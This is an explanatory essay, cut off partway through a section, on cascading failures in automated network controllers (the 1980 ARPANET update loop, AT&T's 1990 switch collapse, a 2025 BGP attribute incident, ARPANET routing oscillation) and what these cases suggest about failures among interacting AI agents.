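# Cascading Failures in Automated Networks and What They Predict for Interacting AI Agents

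## What are automated network controllers, and why compare them with AI agents?

An automated network controller is a program that measures the state of part of a communications network and changes that part's settings without a person approving each change. Telephone companies and internet operators have relied on these programs for decades because links fail and traffic shifts faster than staff can respond. The programs usually work as intended, but occasionally they have reacted to one another in ways no engineer planned and shut down whole networks.

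AI agents are a newer kind of program, in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task with little or no step-by-step approval. Engineers have more than forty years of records on how network controllers fail together, but only a short record for AI agents. How much we can learn about agents from the controller records depends on how both kinds of program work.

### Switches, routers and load balancers

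A telephone switch joins one caller's line to another's, directly or through further switches. A router does a similar job for the internet, where data travel in small addressed pieces called packets. The router looks up each packet's destination in a table and sends the packet out on the matching link. A load balancer spreads incoming requests among a group of servers that all do the same work.

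This happens too quickly for a person to take part. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly survey of internet routing from the Asia-Pacific address registry, puts the time available for one packet at 70 nanoseconds on router hardware carrying 10 terabits per second. That figure seems too high, since at the survey's average packet size of 900 bytes the time would be about 0.7 nanoseconds.

The tables come from control messages, in which switches, routers or agents tell each other about their state, for example that a link is down or that an address is reachable through them. Everything else on the wires is traffic, the calls and data that the network exists to carry. Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, draw the same line between a "control plane", which works out where packets should go, and a "forwarding plane", which moves them. Control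 updates go out on a scale of milliseconds. Management, which involves configuring equipment, takes minutes to days. People traditionally did this work, though Haleplidis and colleagues noted that algorithms were replacing most of the human part.

Control messages usually travel over the same links as the traffic. Congestion can therefore hold up the very messages that might relieve it.

The internet's most important control messages are those of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which separately run networks use to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. APNIC counted about 77,900 such networks at the start of 2026. When a router receives an announcement from a neighbour, it compares the new route with those it already has. If the new route is better, the router adopts it and announces it to all its neighbours, giving itself as the next hop. If a neighbour withdraws a route,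 the router switches to the best remaining one, or sends out its own withdrawal if it has none.

### Feedback, in a shower

Each of these devices is part of a feedback loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, defines feedback as two or more systems influencing each other. A thermostat senses a room's temperature, works out whether it is too low and, if so, switches on the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. Feedback keeps systems steady when conditions change, but it can also make them unstable, and it links parts that would otherwise not affect each other.

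A shower in a building with bad plumbing shows how, because it has several controllers in it. Matzke and Challet (2008), in *Taking a shower in Youth Hostels*, worked out the mathematics. Each bather feels the water and turns a tap. When hot water runs short, the plumbing divides it in proportion to what each tap demands, so one bather's adjustment alters the temperature for everybody. Count cold water as 0 and hot as 1, and suppose that N bathers all set their taps to the same hot fraction φ. Once they demand more hot water than there is, each gets a temperature of

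T = 1 / (1 + N(1 − φ))

At a comfortable halfway temperature, this makes the water N/4 times as sensitive to the tap as it is for a lone bather. With twenty bathers, a turn that would warm the water by one degree for a lone bather warms it by five.

Gain is how strongly a controller reacts to a given change in what it measures. Suppose every bather turns the tap far enough to correct half the error if nobody else were there. A lone bather whose water is two degrees too cold is soon one degree out, then half a degree. If twenty bathers all make that first one-degree turn together, the water warms by five degrees and is now three degrees too hot. They all turn back, and it becomes four and a half degrees too cold. (This arithmetic holds only for small turns, because real taps can turn only so far.) This is oscillation, a repeated swinging between two states because controllers overreact to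 each other's last move. It happens here because each bather still uses a gain that works for one person but is too high for twenty.

Damping is any rule that makes a controller react less, more slowly or at a different time from the others. If each bather turned the tap a fifth as far, the group would reach the right temperature as smoothly as the lone bather did. Waiting for the pipe to clear before turning again would also help, since a bather who doesn't wait is reacting to water from before the last turn. Networks need such rules built in, but don't always have them. APNIC warns that if many networks adopted unstable settings at once, BGP would not damp the resulting oscillation and might well amplify it.

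Matzke and Challet also tested whether differences among the bathers help. They simulated groups of twenty whose taps had a limited number of positions. Groups whose taps all had the same positions tended to settle on the same wrong temperature. Groups whose tap positions varied randomly came closer to the right temperature on average, but their typical member was further from a comfortable temperature. This bears on monoculture, in which members of a population run the same software or model and so tend to fail in the same way. Variety reduces this shared failure but leaves some members worse off.

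### Why large networks fail through interactions

A cascade is a failure in which the fault or overload of one part causes the next part to fail, and so on. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines cascades in terms of positive feedback, meaning that each failure raises the chance of another. Google's example is a group of identical servers. If ten of them each run at 95 percent of capacity and one stops, the other nine would have to run at almost 106 percent to take over its work. Another server then fails, which increases the load on the rest even further.

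Nothing was wrong with the other nine servers, which is typical of failures in large networks. Bush and Meyer (2002) tried to explain such failures in general terms in *Some Internet Architectural Guidelines and Philosophy* (RFC 3439), a memo that sets out two principles for designers of the internet's main trunk networks.

According to the Amplification Principle, large networks behave in ways that small and medium ones don't, and a small disturbance in a large network can cause a huge event. Bush and Meyer cite research on BGP showing that the more densely networks interconnect, the more complicated and often slower the process by which their routers settle on new routes after a change. They also borrow the example of a Boeing 777, which has as many as 150,000 subsystems. It copes well with turbulence and uneven cargo, but microscopic changes in a very few of its main processors could disable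 it. Bush and Meyer advise making sure that a local change has only a local effect.

The Coupling Principle holds that as a system grows, its parts tend to depend on one another more. The more events happen at the same time, the more likely two of them are to interact. (Ten simultaneous events make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.) Control loops that affect each other can also synchronize, so that many routers act at once, and Bush and Meyer recommend adding randomness to break the synchronization. They draw on Charles Perrow, who studied the risks of the telephone network. Perrow calls a system tightly coupled when it has little slack in the timing or order of its steps. A tightly coupled system whose parts also affect distant parts will probably have failure states that nobody foresaw and be hard to recover from them. Bush and Meyer's example is the 1990 collapse of AT&T's long-distance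 network, which they date to 1991.

The two principles come from an informational memo that sets no standard. Bush and Meyer were arguing for simpler networks, and some of their illustrations, such as the gaps in the rings of Saturn, prove little about routers. Neither principle includes numbers, so neither can predict how often a network of a given size will fail. But they do give engineers a reason to examine the connections between parts, even when every part passes its own tests.

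### What AI agents share with routers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an AI agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. This is very close to the thermostat's loop. The report acknowledges that rule-based automation has a loop too, but distinguishes language-model agents as general-purpose. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, treats an AI agent that responds to outages as one more piece of control automation, and expects such an agent to make an outage worse sooner or later.

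Network controllers and AI agents are both populations of programs that act at machine speed on partial and delayed information, often run copies of the same software, and often belong to different owners. The evidence that AI agents fit this description is uneven.

The comparison between network controllers and AI agents works well for speed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documents 30 leading agent products as of the end of 2025. On six of the business platforms among them, an event such as a new email or a database change can trigger an agent that then finishes its task with no human involvement. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among agents can spread faster than a person can intervene.

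Automated network controllers and AI agents both normally work with partial information. Each router on the internet has a slightly different set of routes, so no authoritative map of them exists. When several agents share a task, each has its own context, and often no single record contains all the information.

The network evidence on delay is much more concrete than the evidence for agents. APNIC explains that when routing updates arrive faster than a router can process them, they queue, and the router starts sending its neighbours outdated information about the network. If the queue overflows, the router loses some updates permanently, because BGP has no periodic refresh. It may then keep advertising "ghost" routes to unreachable addresses, or help to form a loop in which packets circle until they expire. Reid and colleagues' nearest equivalent for agents is milder. In their example,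 a system checks an agent's authority at the start of a job but not again when the agent acts, by which time the permission may have lapsed.

Monoculture among agents is easy to document but harder to measure. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The products are less alike than this suggests, because each family contains many versions and nine of the products let customers choose between suppliers. Agents within a single company can be exact copies, since an operator can start many of them from one specification. Reid and colleagues note that any flaw in the specification then appears in every agent.

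The comparison is weakest on ownership for now. Two-thirds of the products in the index support a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, but only six support one for agents to exchange messages with each other. In the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026, systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare, apart from coding tools that start several worker agents at once. Agents mostly interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. The comparison can still apply, because agents can affect each other through shared resources without exchanging messages, as the bathers in the hostel do through the hot water.

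A router follows fixed rules and sends messages in a fixed format, while an AI agent works largely from free text, and a small change in wording can change what it does. An agent can take any action its tools allow, including some its owner never thought of, whereas a router only picks among routes. Agents are also slower, often taking seconds for a step where a router takes milliseconds. An agent may also catch a mistake in a message that a router would pass along.

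### Four patterns and a test

Four patterns recur in the best documented network failures:

- Messages that disable their receivers. A faulty switch or router sends out control messages that crash or swamp its neighbours, and the neighbours send out more of the same.
- Oscillation. Many controllers react to the same congestion at once, move the load somewhere else together, and then have to move it back.
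- Errors passed on through trust. A router accepts a wrong announcement from a neighbour and repeats it as its own, so that each further network hears it from a neighbour it normally has no reason to doubt.
- Repair automation that deepens an outage. Programs meant to restore service do further damage or get in the way of recovery, as in Amazon's cloud in 2025.

A pattern carries over to AI agents if the conditions that produced it in networks also hold for them. The case is stronger if somebody has also observed the pattern among agents. Conditions come first because observed cases are scarce, and a rule that counted only published accidents would dismiss almost every risk. The Gradient Institute's earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), attributes the scarcity partly to the newness of the technology and partly to companies keeping failures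 out of the public record to protect their reputations.

Oscillation in the hostel required several controllers acting on a common supply, a gain too high for the number of controllers, and moves made at the same time. A researcher can check whether a group of AI agents meets those conditions before any accident happens. Reid and colleagues already list a similar failure, a surge in which many agents respond to one signal at once, but its inclusion in a list of risks isn't evidence that it has occurred.

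The test can overstate or understate the risk of failure. The conditions for a failure can hold for years without one, as they do in most networks most of the time, and an experiment that produces a pattern among agents shows that it can happen, but not how often it will. Resemblance alone is not enough to pass the test. If a network failure depended on a timer that only routers have, it fails, even if a mishap among agents looks similar.

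## How can one faulty switch or router disable all the others?

Engineers design networks to survive the loss of a machine. If a switch or router goes silent, its neighbours detect this and reroute traffic. They are less protected against a faulty machine that keeps sending control messages, because they have to process a message before they can tell whether it is bad. In 1980, 1990 and 2025, processing a few such messages disabled healthy machines.

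### The ARPANET, October 1980

The ARPANET was the American research network that the internet grew out of. Its nodes were minicomputers that did the job of today's routers. On 27 October 1980, nearly all of them lost reliable contact with one another for several hours. *Vulnerabilities of network control protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains why. Eric Rosen worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that operated the network, and had helped design its routing method.

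Each node regularly sent out a routing update, a control message that listed its working neighbours and the average delay on the line to each. Every node that received the update passed it on to all its neighbours, including the one that had sent it. The copy sent back served as a receipt. If a neighbour did not return an equally recent update within about 100 milliseconds, the sender sent the update again. An update normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second.

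Nodes that copy everything to everyone need a rule for when to stop. Each update therefore carried a sequence number, one higher than the last, and a node passed an update on only if it was later than the one it already held from the same source. The number was six bits long, so it ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. A node couldn't simply treat the larger number as the later one, since update 2 might well have come after update 63. Instead, update n counted as later than update m if either

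- n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or
- n < m and m − n > 32.

If the 64 numbers are arranged in order around a clock face, n is later than m when the shorter way from m to n is clockwise. If the two are opposite, the larger number counts as later. No node could create more than a dozen updates a minute, so its numbers took over five minutes to repeat. Every copy of an old update should have disappeared well before then.

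On the day of the outage, three updates from node 50 were in circulation at once, with the numbers 8, 40 and 44. Under the rule, each of them was later than one of the others:

| Update a node holds | Update that arrives | Difference | Which is later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 32, and 40 is larger | 40 |
| 40 | 44 | 4, and 44 is larger | 44 |
| 44 | 8 | 36, and 8 is smaller | 8 |

A node that held update 8 replaced it with update 40 and sent copies to all its neighbours. It then did the same with 44, and then with 8 again. Each of the three updates could replace the one before it in this cycle, so the copying never stopped. When Rosen and colleagues examined the memory of several nodes, they found nearly all of it filled with updates waiting in the order 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44.

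This work took up most of the nodes' processing time as well as their memory. Neighbouring nodes tested the line between them by exchanging short greetings, but a node with no free memory couldn't receive any. Its software then marked the line as down, although the line was fine, and users lost their connections.

The designers had tried to prevent this with the limit of a dozen updates a minute. This rate limit, a cap on how many messages a part may send in a given time, was meant to stop routing from using too much of each machine's capacity. But it applied only to new updates. Node 50 was off the network throughout the outage and created none, while the other nodes could pass on existing updates as often as the rule for "later" allowed.

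The three numbers probably came from a single update. In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000, so each has one 1 fewer than the last. The updates were otherwise identical. Node 50 and its neighbour, node 29, both had hardware trouble at the time, and node 29 was dropping bits. Rosen concluded that one of them had sent update 44 again at least twice and lost a bit from its number each time. (The original could also have been 8, with bits added, but that kind of fault was much rarer.)

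Updates carried a checksum, a value computed from the contents that lets the receiver detect damage. It didn't help because a node that resent an update rebuilt it from its own tables, and checking the tables at every use would have taken too much processing time or memory. The hardware could also detect single lost bits, but the operators had switched this feature off because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the machine until someone went there to restart it.

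Restarting nodes one at a time didn't work. The operators tried it on several machines in their own building, which ran well until they rejoined the network. A restart wipes a node's tables, and a node with empty tables accepts whatever update it receives first. Its neighbours still had all three updates and sent them straight back. According to Rosen, restarting every node at the same time would have cleared the problem instantly.

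The operators succeeded with a patch that made each node ignore all updates from node 50. This did no harm, since node 50 was down anyway. A patched node discarded the three updates however often its neighbours sent them, so the operators could fix the nodes one at a time and each one stayed fixed.

This remedy took no more than an hour to work out, but several more to apply. Most nodes had no staff on site, and the control centre could reach them only through the network that had failed. Patching every node normally took minutes, but under these conditions it could take three or four hours.

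To keep this from happening again, the engineers changed "≤ 32" in the rule to "< 32". Updates 8 and 40 are exactly 32 apart, so neither now counts as later than the other. A node that holds 8 ignores both 40 and 44. A node that holds 40 may still move to 44 and then to 8, where it stops.

Rosen warned that this might not prevent related problems. Updates 0, 20 and 40, for example, would still replace one another for ever under the new rule. Two lost bits can no longer cause a loop, because one of them would have to be the leftmost bit, which is worth 32, and losing it always leaves two of the three numbers exactly 32 apart. Three lost bits still can, for example by turning 63 into 47 and 30. Rosen wanted a more general safeguard, an alarm that would detect when any process was using too much of a node and put the node into a state from which the control centre could reload it.

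### AT&T, January 1990

AT&T's long-distance telephone network had 114 large computerized switches of one model, the 4ESS. They set up calls by exchanging control messages, called signalling, over a separate network from the one that carried the calls. In mid-December 1989 AT&T installed new signalling software on all 114 switches. It ran without major trouble through the Christmas season and failed on the afternoon of 15 January 1990.

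Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained the failure to the trade magazine *Telephony* a week later. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, passed the explanation on to a mailing list about computer risks. The news site btw.media adds details from AT&T's own technical report. Together they give this sequence:

1. A piece of equipment in the New York switch developed a fault. The switch reset it, which took four to six seconds, and sent the other switches a message that it was taking no new calls.
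2. The reset worked. New York went back into service and began sending out calls.
3. A neighbouring switch received the first of these calls and began to change its record of New York from "out of service" to "in service".
4. A second call from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of the first, before the neighbour had finished. It damaged data in the processor that handled the neighbour's signalling.
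5. The processor detected the damage and shut down to avoid spreading it. A backup processor took over, but it ran the same software, and another pair of closely spaced calls could shut it down too.
6. The neighbour sent a message that it was out of service, reset itself and began sending out calls again. This exposed every switch connected to it to the same danger.

The new software changed how a switch detected a neighbour's recovery. Previously, the recovering switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. After December, its neighbours treated the first call from it as the sign of recovery. This was quicker, but it meant that a switch was updating its records just as calls began to arrive. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper from California Polytechnic State University, adds that messages had piled up in New York during the reset,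 which would have made closely spaced pairs more likely.

The programming mistake itself may have been a single misplaced word. This is a simplified version of the pseudocode that Burke gives:

```
while messages are waiting:
    switch (type of message):
        case incoming call:
            if the sender is marked "out of service":
                if the write buffer is empty:
                    mark the sender "in service"
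                else:
                    break            // the mistake
            process the message and set pointers to its optional data
            break
    work on the optional data
```

In the C programming language, a "break" inside an "if" ends the "switch" or loop around the "if". The programmer apparently meant it to end only the "if", so that the program would go on to process the message. When a second call arrived while the write buffer was still in use, the program instead jumped to the last line and worked on optional data without having set the pointers to it. This overwrote data that the switch needed.

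This version fits the timing but isn't certain. Leonard (1990), in *problems/risks due to programming language, stories requested*, quotes a forwarded message that gave the same account four days after the outage. But the source code isn't public, as btw.media points out, and AT&T itself said only that closely spaced messages damaged data.

Whether better testing would have caught the mistake is also open to argument. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note written to illustrate a software-testing tool, argues that testers would very likely have found it if they had run every branch of the program at least once. That is probably right if the "break" story is right and the testers had also noticed the damaged data. But AT&T did test the software extensively, and the faulty branch ran only when a second message arrived within a hundredth of a second of the first, while a neighbouring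 switch was recovering.

Burke describes AT&T's network as a "paranoid democracy" in which switches and their parts constantly monitored one another and isolated any that seemed defective. This protects the network when one switch fails and the others are sound. But in January 1990 every switch had the same defect, and each time one took itself out of service, its return could disable others. AT&T officials told the *New York Times* that the trouble could have begun at any of the 114 switches (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*).

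AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which didn't work. They then reduced the signalling load by suspending traffic on backup signalling links, and the switches stayed up. Service was back to normal by 11:30 p.m., nine hours after the failure began. The next day AT&T went back to the old software.

A rough calculation shows why a lighter load helped so much. Suppose that calls from one switch reach a neighbour at random, at an average of λ per second, and that the neighbour is vulnerable for T seconds. Another call follows any given one within a hundredth of a second with a probability of about 0.01λ, so the expected number of dangerous pairs is about

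0.01 × λ² × T

At an illustrative rate of ten calls a second, four vulnerable seconds would contain four dangerous pairs on average, compared with 0.04 at one call a second. A tenth of the load therefore produces a hundredth of the dangerous pairs, and the cascade dies out once each returning switch disables fewer than one other on average. Falling demand late in the evening would have helped in the same way.

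Sources disagree about how many calls the outage blocked. Burke puts it at over 50 million, and btw.media traces a figure of 50 million to the news agency UPI. Bad.Technology's *AT&T Long-Distance Collapse* gives 75 million, but gets the year of the outage wrong. The best evidence is AT&T's own count, in its employee sheet *Questions and Answers on Network Service* (1990). Callers attempted 148 million calls on 15 January and completed 83 million, 35 million of them during the outage.

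That leaves 65 million failed attempts for the whole day, so 75 million can't be right. About a quarter of attempts fail even on a typical day because the line is busy or the caller hangs up, so the outage didn't cause all 65 million failures. If the 48 million calls that got through outside the outage were the usual three-quarters of attempts, about 16 million attempts failed outside it and 49 million during it. The figure of 50 million is about right, but it counts attempts, and many callers must have tried more than once.

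Similar failures followed in 1991. Time magazine reported that on 26 June, 6.3 million customers in and around Washington, D.C., lost telephone service for up to eight hours, and circuits failed in southern California the same day. Pennsylvania and San Francisco had outages soon afterwards. In these outages, a flood of messages shut down signalling computers made by DSC Communications. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reported that by September the Federal Communications Commission was preparing to ask telephone companies for safeguards to stop failures in one part of the network from spreading to others.

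### The malformed attribute, May 2025

The internet has a similar weakness in the way BGP handles errors. Neighbouring routers exchange routes over a standing connection called a session. Each route consists of a block of addresses and some attributes, such as the list of networks it has passed through.

Engineers keep inventing new attributes, and many routers in use don't recognize them. BGP therefore has "transitive" attributes, which a router passes on unread if it doesn't recognize them. Two distant networks can then use a new feature even if the networks between them don't support it.

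Under BGP's original rules, a router that found a malformed attribute had to close its session with the neighbour that had sent it, and so lost every route it had learned from that neighbour, including the good ones. Chen, Scudder and colleagues (2015), in *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages*, explain why this is a particular problem with transitive attributes. A malformed attribute can pass through many routers that don't check it, and when it reaches one that does, that router cuts off a neighbour that may not be at fault. By then there may be many copies, so one bad message can close many sessions.

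Reopening the session doesn't solve the problem. APNIC's *Notes from NANOG 89* (2023), a report on a meeting of network operators, explains that the neighbour resends its routes, including the bad one, and the session closes again. This repeats until the bad route disappears. The restarted ARPANET nodes had the same problem because their neighbours still had the updates that had disabled them.

Chen and colleagues' document, also known as RFC 7606, is the standard that replaced the old rule in August 2015. It sets out four responses to an error, from mildest to most severe:

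- The router drops the malformed attribute and keeps the route. It may do this only if the attribute has no effect on which routes it chooses.
- It treats the routes in the faulty message as withdrawn and keeps all the others. Chen and colleagues generally prefer this response.
- It ignores all further routes of the same type from that neighbour, such as all those for one version of internet addresses.
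- It closes the session. This remains necessary when, for example, the router can't work out which addresses the message is about.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that if routers within one network drop different routes, packets can loop or be lost. They expected this to be rare, and less harmful than closing sessions.

At 7:00 UTC on 20 May 2025, nearly ten years later, a malformed attribute still closed sessions across the internet. Ben Cartwright-Cox, who runs the monitoring service bgp.tools, reconstructed the incident from the service's archive in *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (benjojo, 2025). An otherwise ordinary route carried an attribute called Prefix-SID, whose contents were all zeros.

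Prefix-SID helps routers steer packets within a single network, so it should not have appeared on the open internet. *Segment Routing Prefix Segment Identifier Extensions for BGP*, the standard by Previdi, Filsfils and colleagues that defines it, requires routers to discard it when it comes from an outside network, unless their operator has chosen to accept it. benjojo suspects that someone had configured a connection to another network as an internal one. The most likely source was one of two carriers, Starcloud or Hutchison, but the evidence doesn't show which.

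The effect depended on whose software received the route:

| Software | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco IOS-XR and Nokia SR-OS, with RFC 7606 handling on | Filtered out the problem | No disruption |
| Juniper Junos, common among large carriers | Kept its sessions open and passed the attribute on | Neighbours received it |
| BIRD, common at internet exchanges, where many networks meet | Passed the attribute on, because it doesn't support Prefix-SID | Many more networks received it |
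| Arista EOS | Closed the session | Network lost that connection |

A network with Arista routers that got its internet access through a carrier with Juniper routers could therefore go offline, probably for up to ten minutes. benjojo counted about 100 affected networks. Routers that had lost sessions also switched to other routes, which produced a burst of control messages. The monitoring service normally received 20,000 to 30,000 messages a second, but received over 150,000 a second during the incident.

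RFC 7606 failed to prevent this partly because a standard has no effect until manufacturers build it in and operators switch it on. *Grave flaws in BGP Error handling* (benjojo, 2023) had found both steps missing in many places. The research followed an incident in June 2023, when a small Brazilian network announced a route with an unfinished attribute and Juniper routers elsewhere closed their sessions. Juniper and Nokia offered the newer error handling, but operators had to turn it on. Extreme Networks, another manufacturer, said that it generally followed the older standard, which requires routers to close the session. CERT/CC's *Multiple BGP implementations are vulnerable to improperly formatted BGP updates* (2023) warned operators about the problem that September.

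Software that had adopted the newer rules could still implement them incorrectly. For the 2023 research, benjojo sent routers random data in one type of attribute after another, with a BIRD router in between to filter out anything that couldn't spread. Two open-source programs that followed RFC 7606, FRR and OpenBGPD, still closed sessions over particular attributes. Random tests like these can also miss faults. Arista's software had no errors in them, according to APNIC, but it failed in 2025.

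Juniper's routers had disconnected in 2023, but in 2025 they stayed up and passed the problem on. Their error handling kept their own sessions open but didn't inspect every part of a message, so a malformed attribute could reach the next router. In *BGP malformed update/attribute list* (den Otter and Stitt, 2025), an exchange between operators on the day of the incident, Niels den Otter noted that Juniper's setting protected the operator's own sessions, but networks downstream might still suffer.

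The standard itself also still has a gap, because a router can't treat addresses as withdrawn if a message is too garbled to show which addresses it is about. Five months after the incident, *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025) proposed changes to how routers handle such messages.

### Three ingredients, in different amounts

All three failures required a group of machines with the same weakness, a message that reached them intact, and a protective reaction that sent out more messages. The effects of those messages mostly determined how far each failure spread.

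At AT&T, a switch that shut down to protect the network came back a few seconds later and sent out calls that could disable any switch connected to it. Each failure could therefore cause several more.

On the internet in 2025, closing a session set off a flood of new routing messages, but these were well formed and disabled no routers. The bad route could return only to a router that had already closed a session over it. This is probably the main reason the damage stopped at about 100 networks, although the attribute travelled much further.

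The ARPANET fits the pattern less well. The extra copies of the three updates came from the rules that made sure every node received every update, not from nodes declaring their lines down when the greetings stopped. These rules were also protective, since they guarded against lost messages, and resending a lost update probably produced the wrong numbers in the first place.

The messages got through for different reasons as well. The ARPANET's updates passed every check the nodes made, and the 2025 attribute crossed routers that didn't check it. AT&T's messages were ordinary telephone calls whose only fault was their timing. A filter for malformed messages could have stopped the 2025 incident, but it would have let all of AT&T's calls through.

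Identical software did the most damage at AT&T, where it disabled the backup processors along with the main ones. The 2025 incident complicates the case against monoculture, because it happened only where routers that passed the attribute on were connected to routers that couldn't handle it. If every router had run Arista's software, the first to receive the bad route from its source would have closed the session, and the route would have gone no further. If every router had run Juniper's software with error handling on, the route would have spread throughout the network without closing any sessions.

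The same conditions could hold for AI agents, many of which share a model. They may pass text to each other without checking it, and an agent that hits an error may restart and resend its requests. Unlike switches and routers, agents often reword what they pass on, which could remove a harmful message or make it worse. Restarting a single agent could also fail for the same reason that restarting a single router failed on the ARPANET. If the text that caused the trouble is still in a shared document or another agent's messages, the restarted agent will read it again.

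## Why do controllers that react to the same congestion swing together?

Controllers can swing back and forth even when each works exactly as its designers intended, because they all react to the same congestion. The ARPANET outage of 1980, by contrast, started with failing hardware, and AT&T's collapse started with a programming mistake.

### Two links on the ARPANET

In the 1980s, the ARPANET's nodes swung together when traffic was heavy. Khanna and Zinky, who worked at the company that ran the network, explain why in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (1989). The paper covers the same routing method whose updates filled the nodes' memory in 1980.

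The company had installed that method in May 1979. Each node averaged the delay on its lines over ten seconds and sent the other nodes a new figure if the average had changed significantly. Every node used the latest figures to send packets along the path with the lowest total delay.

This works only if the delay over the last ten seconds predicts the delay over the next ten well. It does on a quiet network, where delay is mostly the time a packet takes to get onto the line and travel along it. On a busy network, packets spend much of their time in queues. The length of a queue depends on where the nodes send their traffic, and they change that when they receive the report.

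In an example from Khanna and Zinky, two equally fast links, A and B, join two halves of a network, and most of the traffic between the halves happens to be on A. A queue builds up there, and a node reports a long delay. Every other node receives the report, calculates that B has the shorter delay and moves its traffic to B. At the next measurement B has the queue and A is almost empty, so the traffic moves back. This goes on until traffic falls.

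They blame three features of the method:

- The range of costs was too wide. Where all lines ran at 56 kilobits per second, a heavily loaded line could look 20 times worse than a lightly loaded one. If the network also had slower lines, of 9.6 kilobits, the ratio could reach 127. A path of 127 hops (steps from one node to the next) could then look better than a single hop.
- Nothing limited how far a line's cost could change from one report to the next.
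- All the nodes reacted at once. Nobody had designed them to keep time with each other, but they handled reports as a high priority, and a report crossed the network in far less time than usually passed before the next one.

While the traffic swung, half the capacity between the two regions was idle at any moment. The swings also caused large changes in delay, each of which triggered another report and more recalculation of routes.

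Villamizar, in a draft on route stability, recalls that severe oscillations on the internet of the mid-1990s could make routers fail, which caused more oscillation and eventually brought down a provider's whole network. This suggests that oscillation could start a cascade. But Villamizar adds that often the only record of such meltdowns is a discussion among engineers, so it is hard to know how common they were.

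### The repair of July 1987

Khanna and Zinky stopped trying to find the quickest path for every packet. When traffic is light, each node can take the best path for itself without harming the others. Under heavy load, these choices interfere with each other, and it is better to move only some of the traffic off a busy line.

Their new software left the route calculation alone and changed only the cost that a node reported for each line:

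1. It estimated from the delay how full the line was, and averaged this with earlier estimates.
2. It converted the result into a cost of between one and three hops. A full line could therefore look no worse than a detour of two extra hops. For an ordinary 56-kilobit line, the cost didn't rise at all until the line was half full.
3. It let the cost change by only a little more than half a hop per report, and ignored changes of much less than that.
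4. It gave a newly connected line the highest cost at first and lowered it in steps, so that traffic moved onto the line gradually.

These changes reduced the gain. In Khanna and Zinky's model of the network, an average line lost over 90 percent of its traffic if its reported cost reached four hops. The old method reported that cost once the line was about 75 percent full. At the same load, the new software would report two hops, and the line would lose less than 30 percent of its traffic. The load could still swing a little around its balance point, but the swings no longer emptied the line.

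Measurements from peak hours before and after the change show the effect:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Routing updates per line per second | 2.04 | 1.74 |
| Seconds between one node's updates | 22.1 | 26.3 |
| Hops on the path taken | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Hops on the shortest possible path | 3.97 | 3.24 |

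Delay fell by 46 percent even though traffic rose by 13 percent. Khanna and Zinky also report 19 percent fewer updates, but that figure matches the increase in the interval between updates, and the number of updates per line fell by about 15 percent.

Khanna and Zinky acknowledge that the new routing wasn't the only cause of the improvement. The shortest possible paths for the traffic they measured afterwards were 18 percent shorter. If delay is proportional to the number of hops, this alone would have reduced it to about 519 milliseconds, which is two-fifths of the improvement. The routing would then account for the other three-fifths, consistent with their view that it caused most of the reduction. The number of packets lost to congestion also dropped sharply.

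The repair did not address the third cause, which was that the nodes all reacted at once. An ARPANET packet carried its destination but not its route, so each node chose the next hop itself. This was only safe if all the nodes used the same link costs. If some had waited before recalculating, packets could have looped between nodes, and preventing that would have meant redesigning the packets.

### Gain and timing in numbers

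A simple calculation shows why a lower gain can be enough. The numbers are invented. Suppose that two equal links share a fixed amount of traffic, and let d be the difference between one link's share and 50 percent. In each round all the controllers see the imbalance and react to it, and the deviation becomes

d → −g × d

Here g is the gain of the whole group. If g is below 1, each swing is smaller than the last and the traffic settles. If g is above 1, the swings grow. (The twenty bathers in the hostel had a g of 1.5, since they went from two degrees too cold to three too hot.)

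If g is 2 and a link starts with 60 percent of the traffic, its deviation goes from 10 points to −20, then to 40. A further step to −80 would put the link's share below zero, so the link is empty.

Suppose instead that only half the controllers, chosen at random, move in each round. When all of them moved, the first reaction changed the deviation by 30 points, from 10 to −20. Half of them produce half the change, so the deviation goes from 10 to −5. The factor is now −0.5 instead of −2, and the traffic settles:

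| Round | Share if all controllers move | Share if half of them move |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 90% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 48.75% |

If a fraction p of the controllers moves in each round, the factor is 1 − p(1 + g), and the swings die out as long as p is less than 2/(1 + g). When g is 2, p must be less than two-thirds.

Reducing the gain g to 0.5 and letting every controller move gives the same shares as the right-hand column. Engineers can therefore lower the gain or stagger the moves, but only lowering the gain was practical on the ARPANET.

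The calculation doesn't depend on what the controllers are, so it would also apply to language models choosing between two roads. It assumes a fixed amount of traffic, but if senders retry whatever gets lost, congestion can increase the load as well as shift it.

### How timers fall into step

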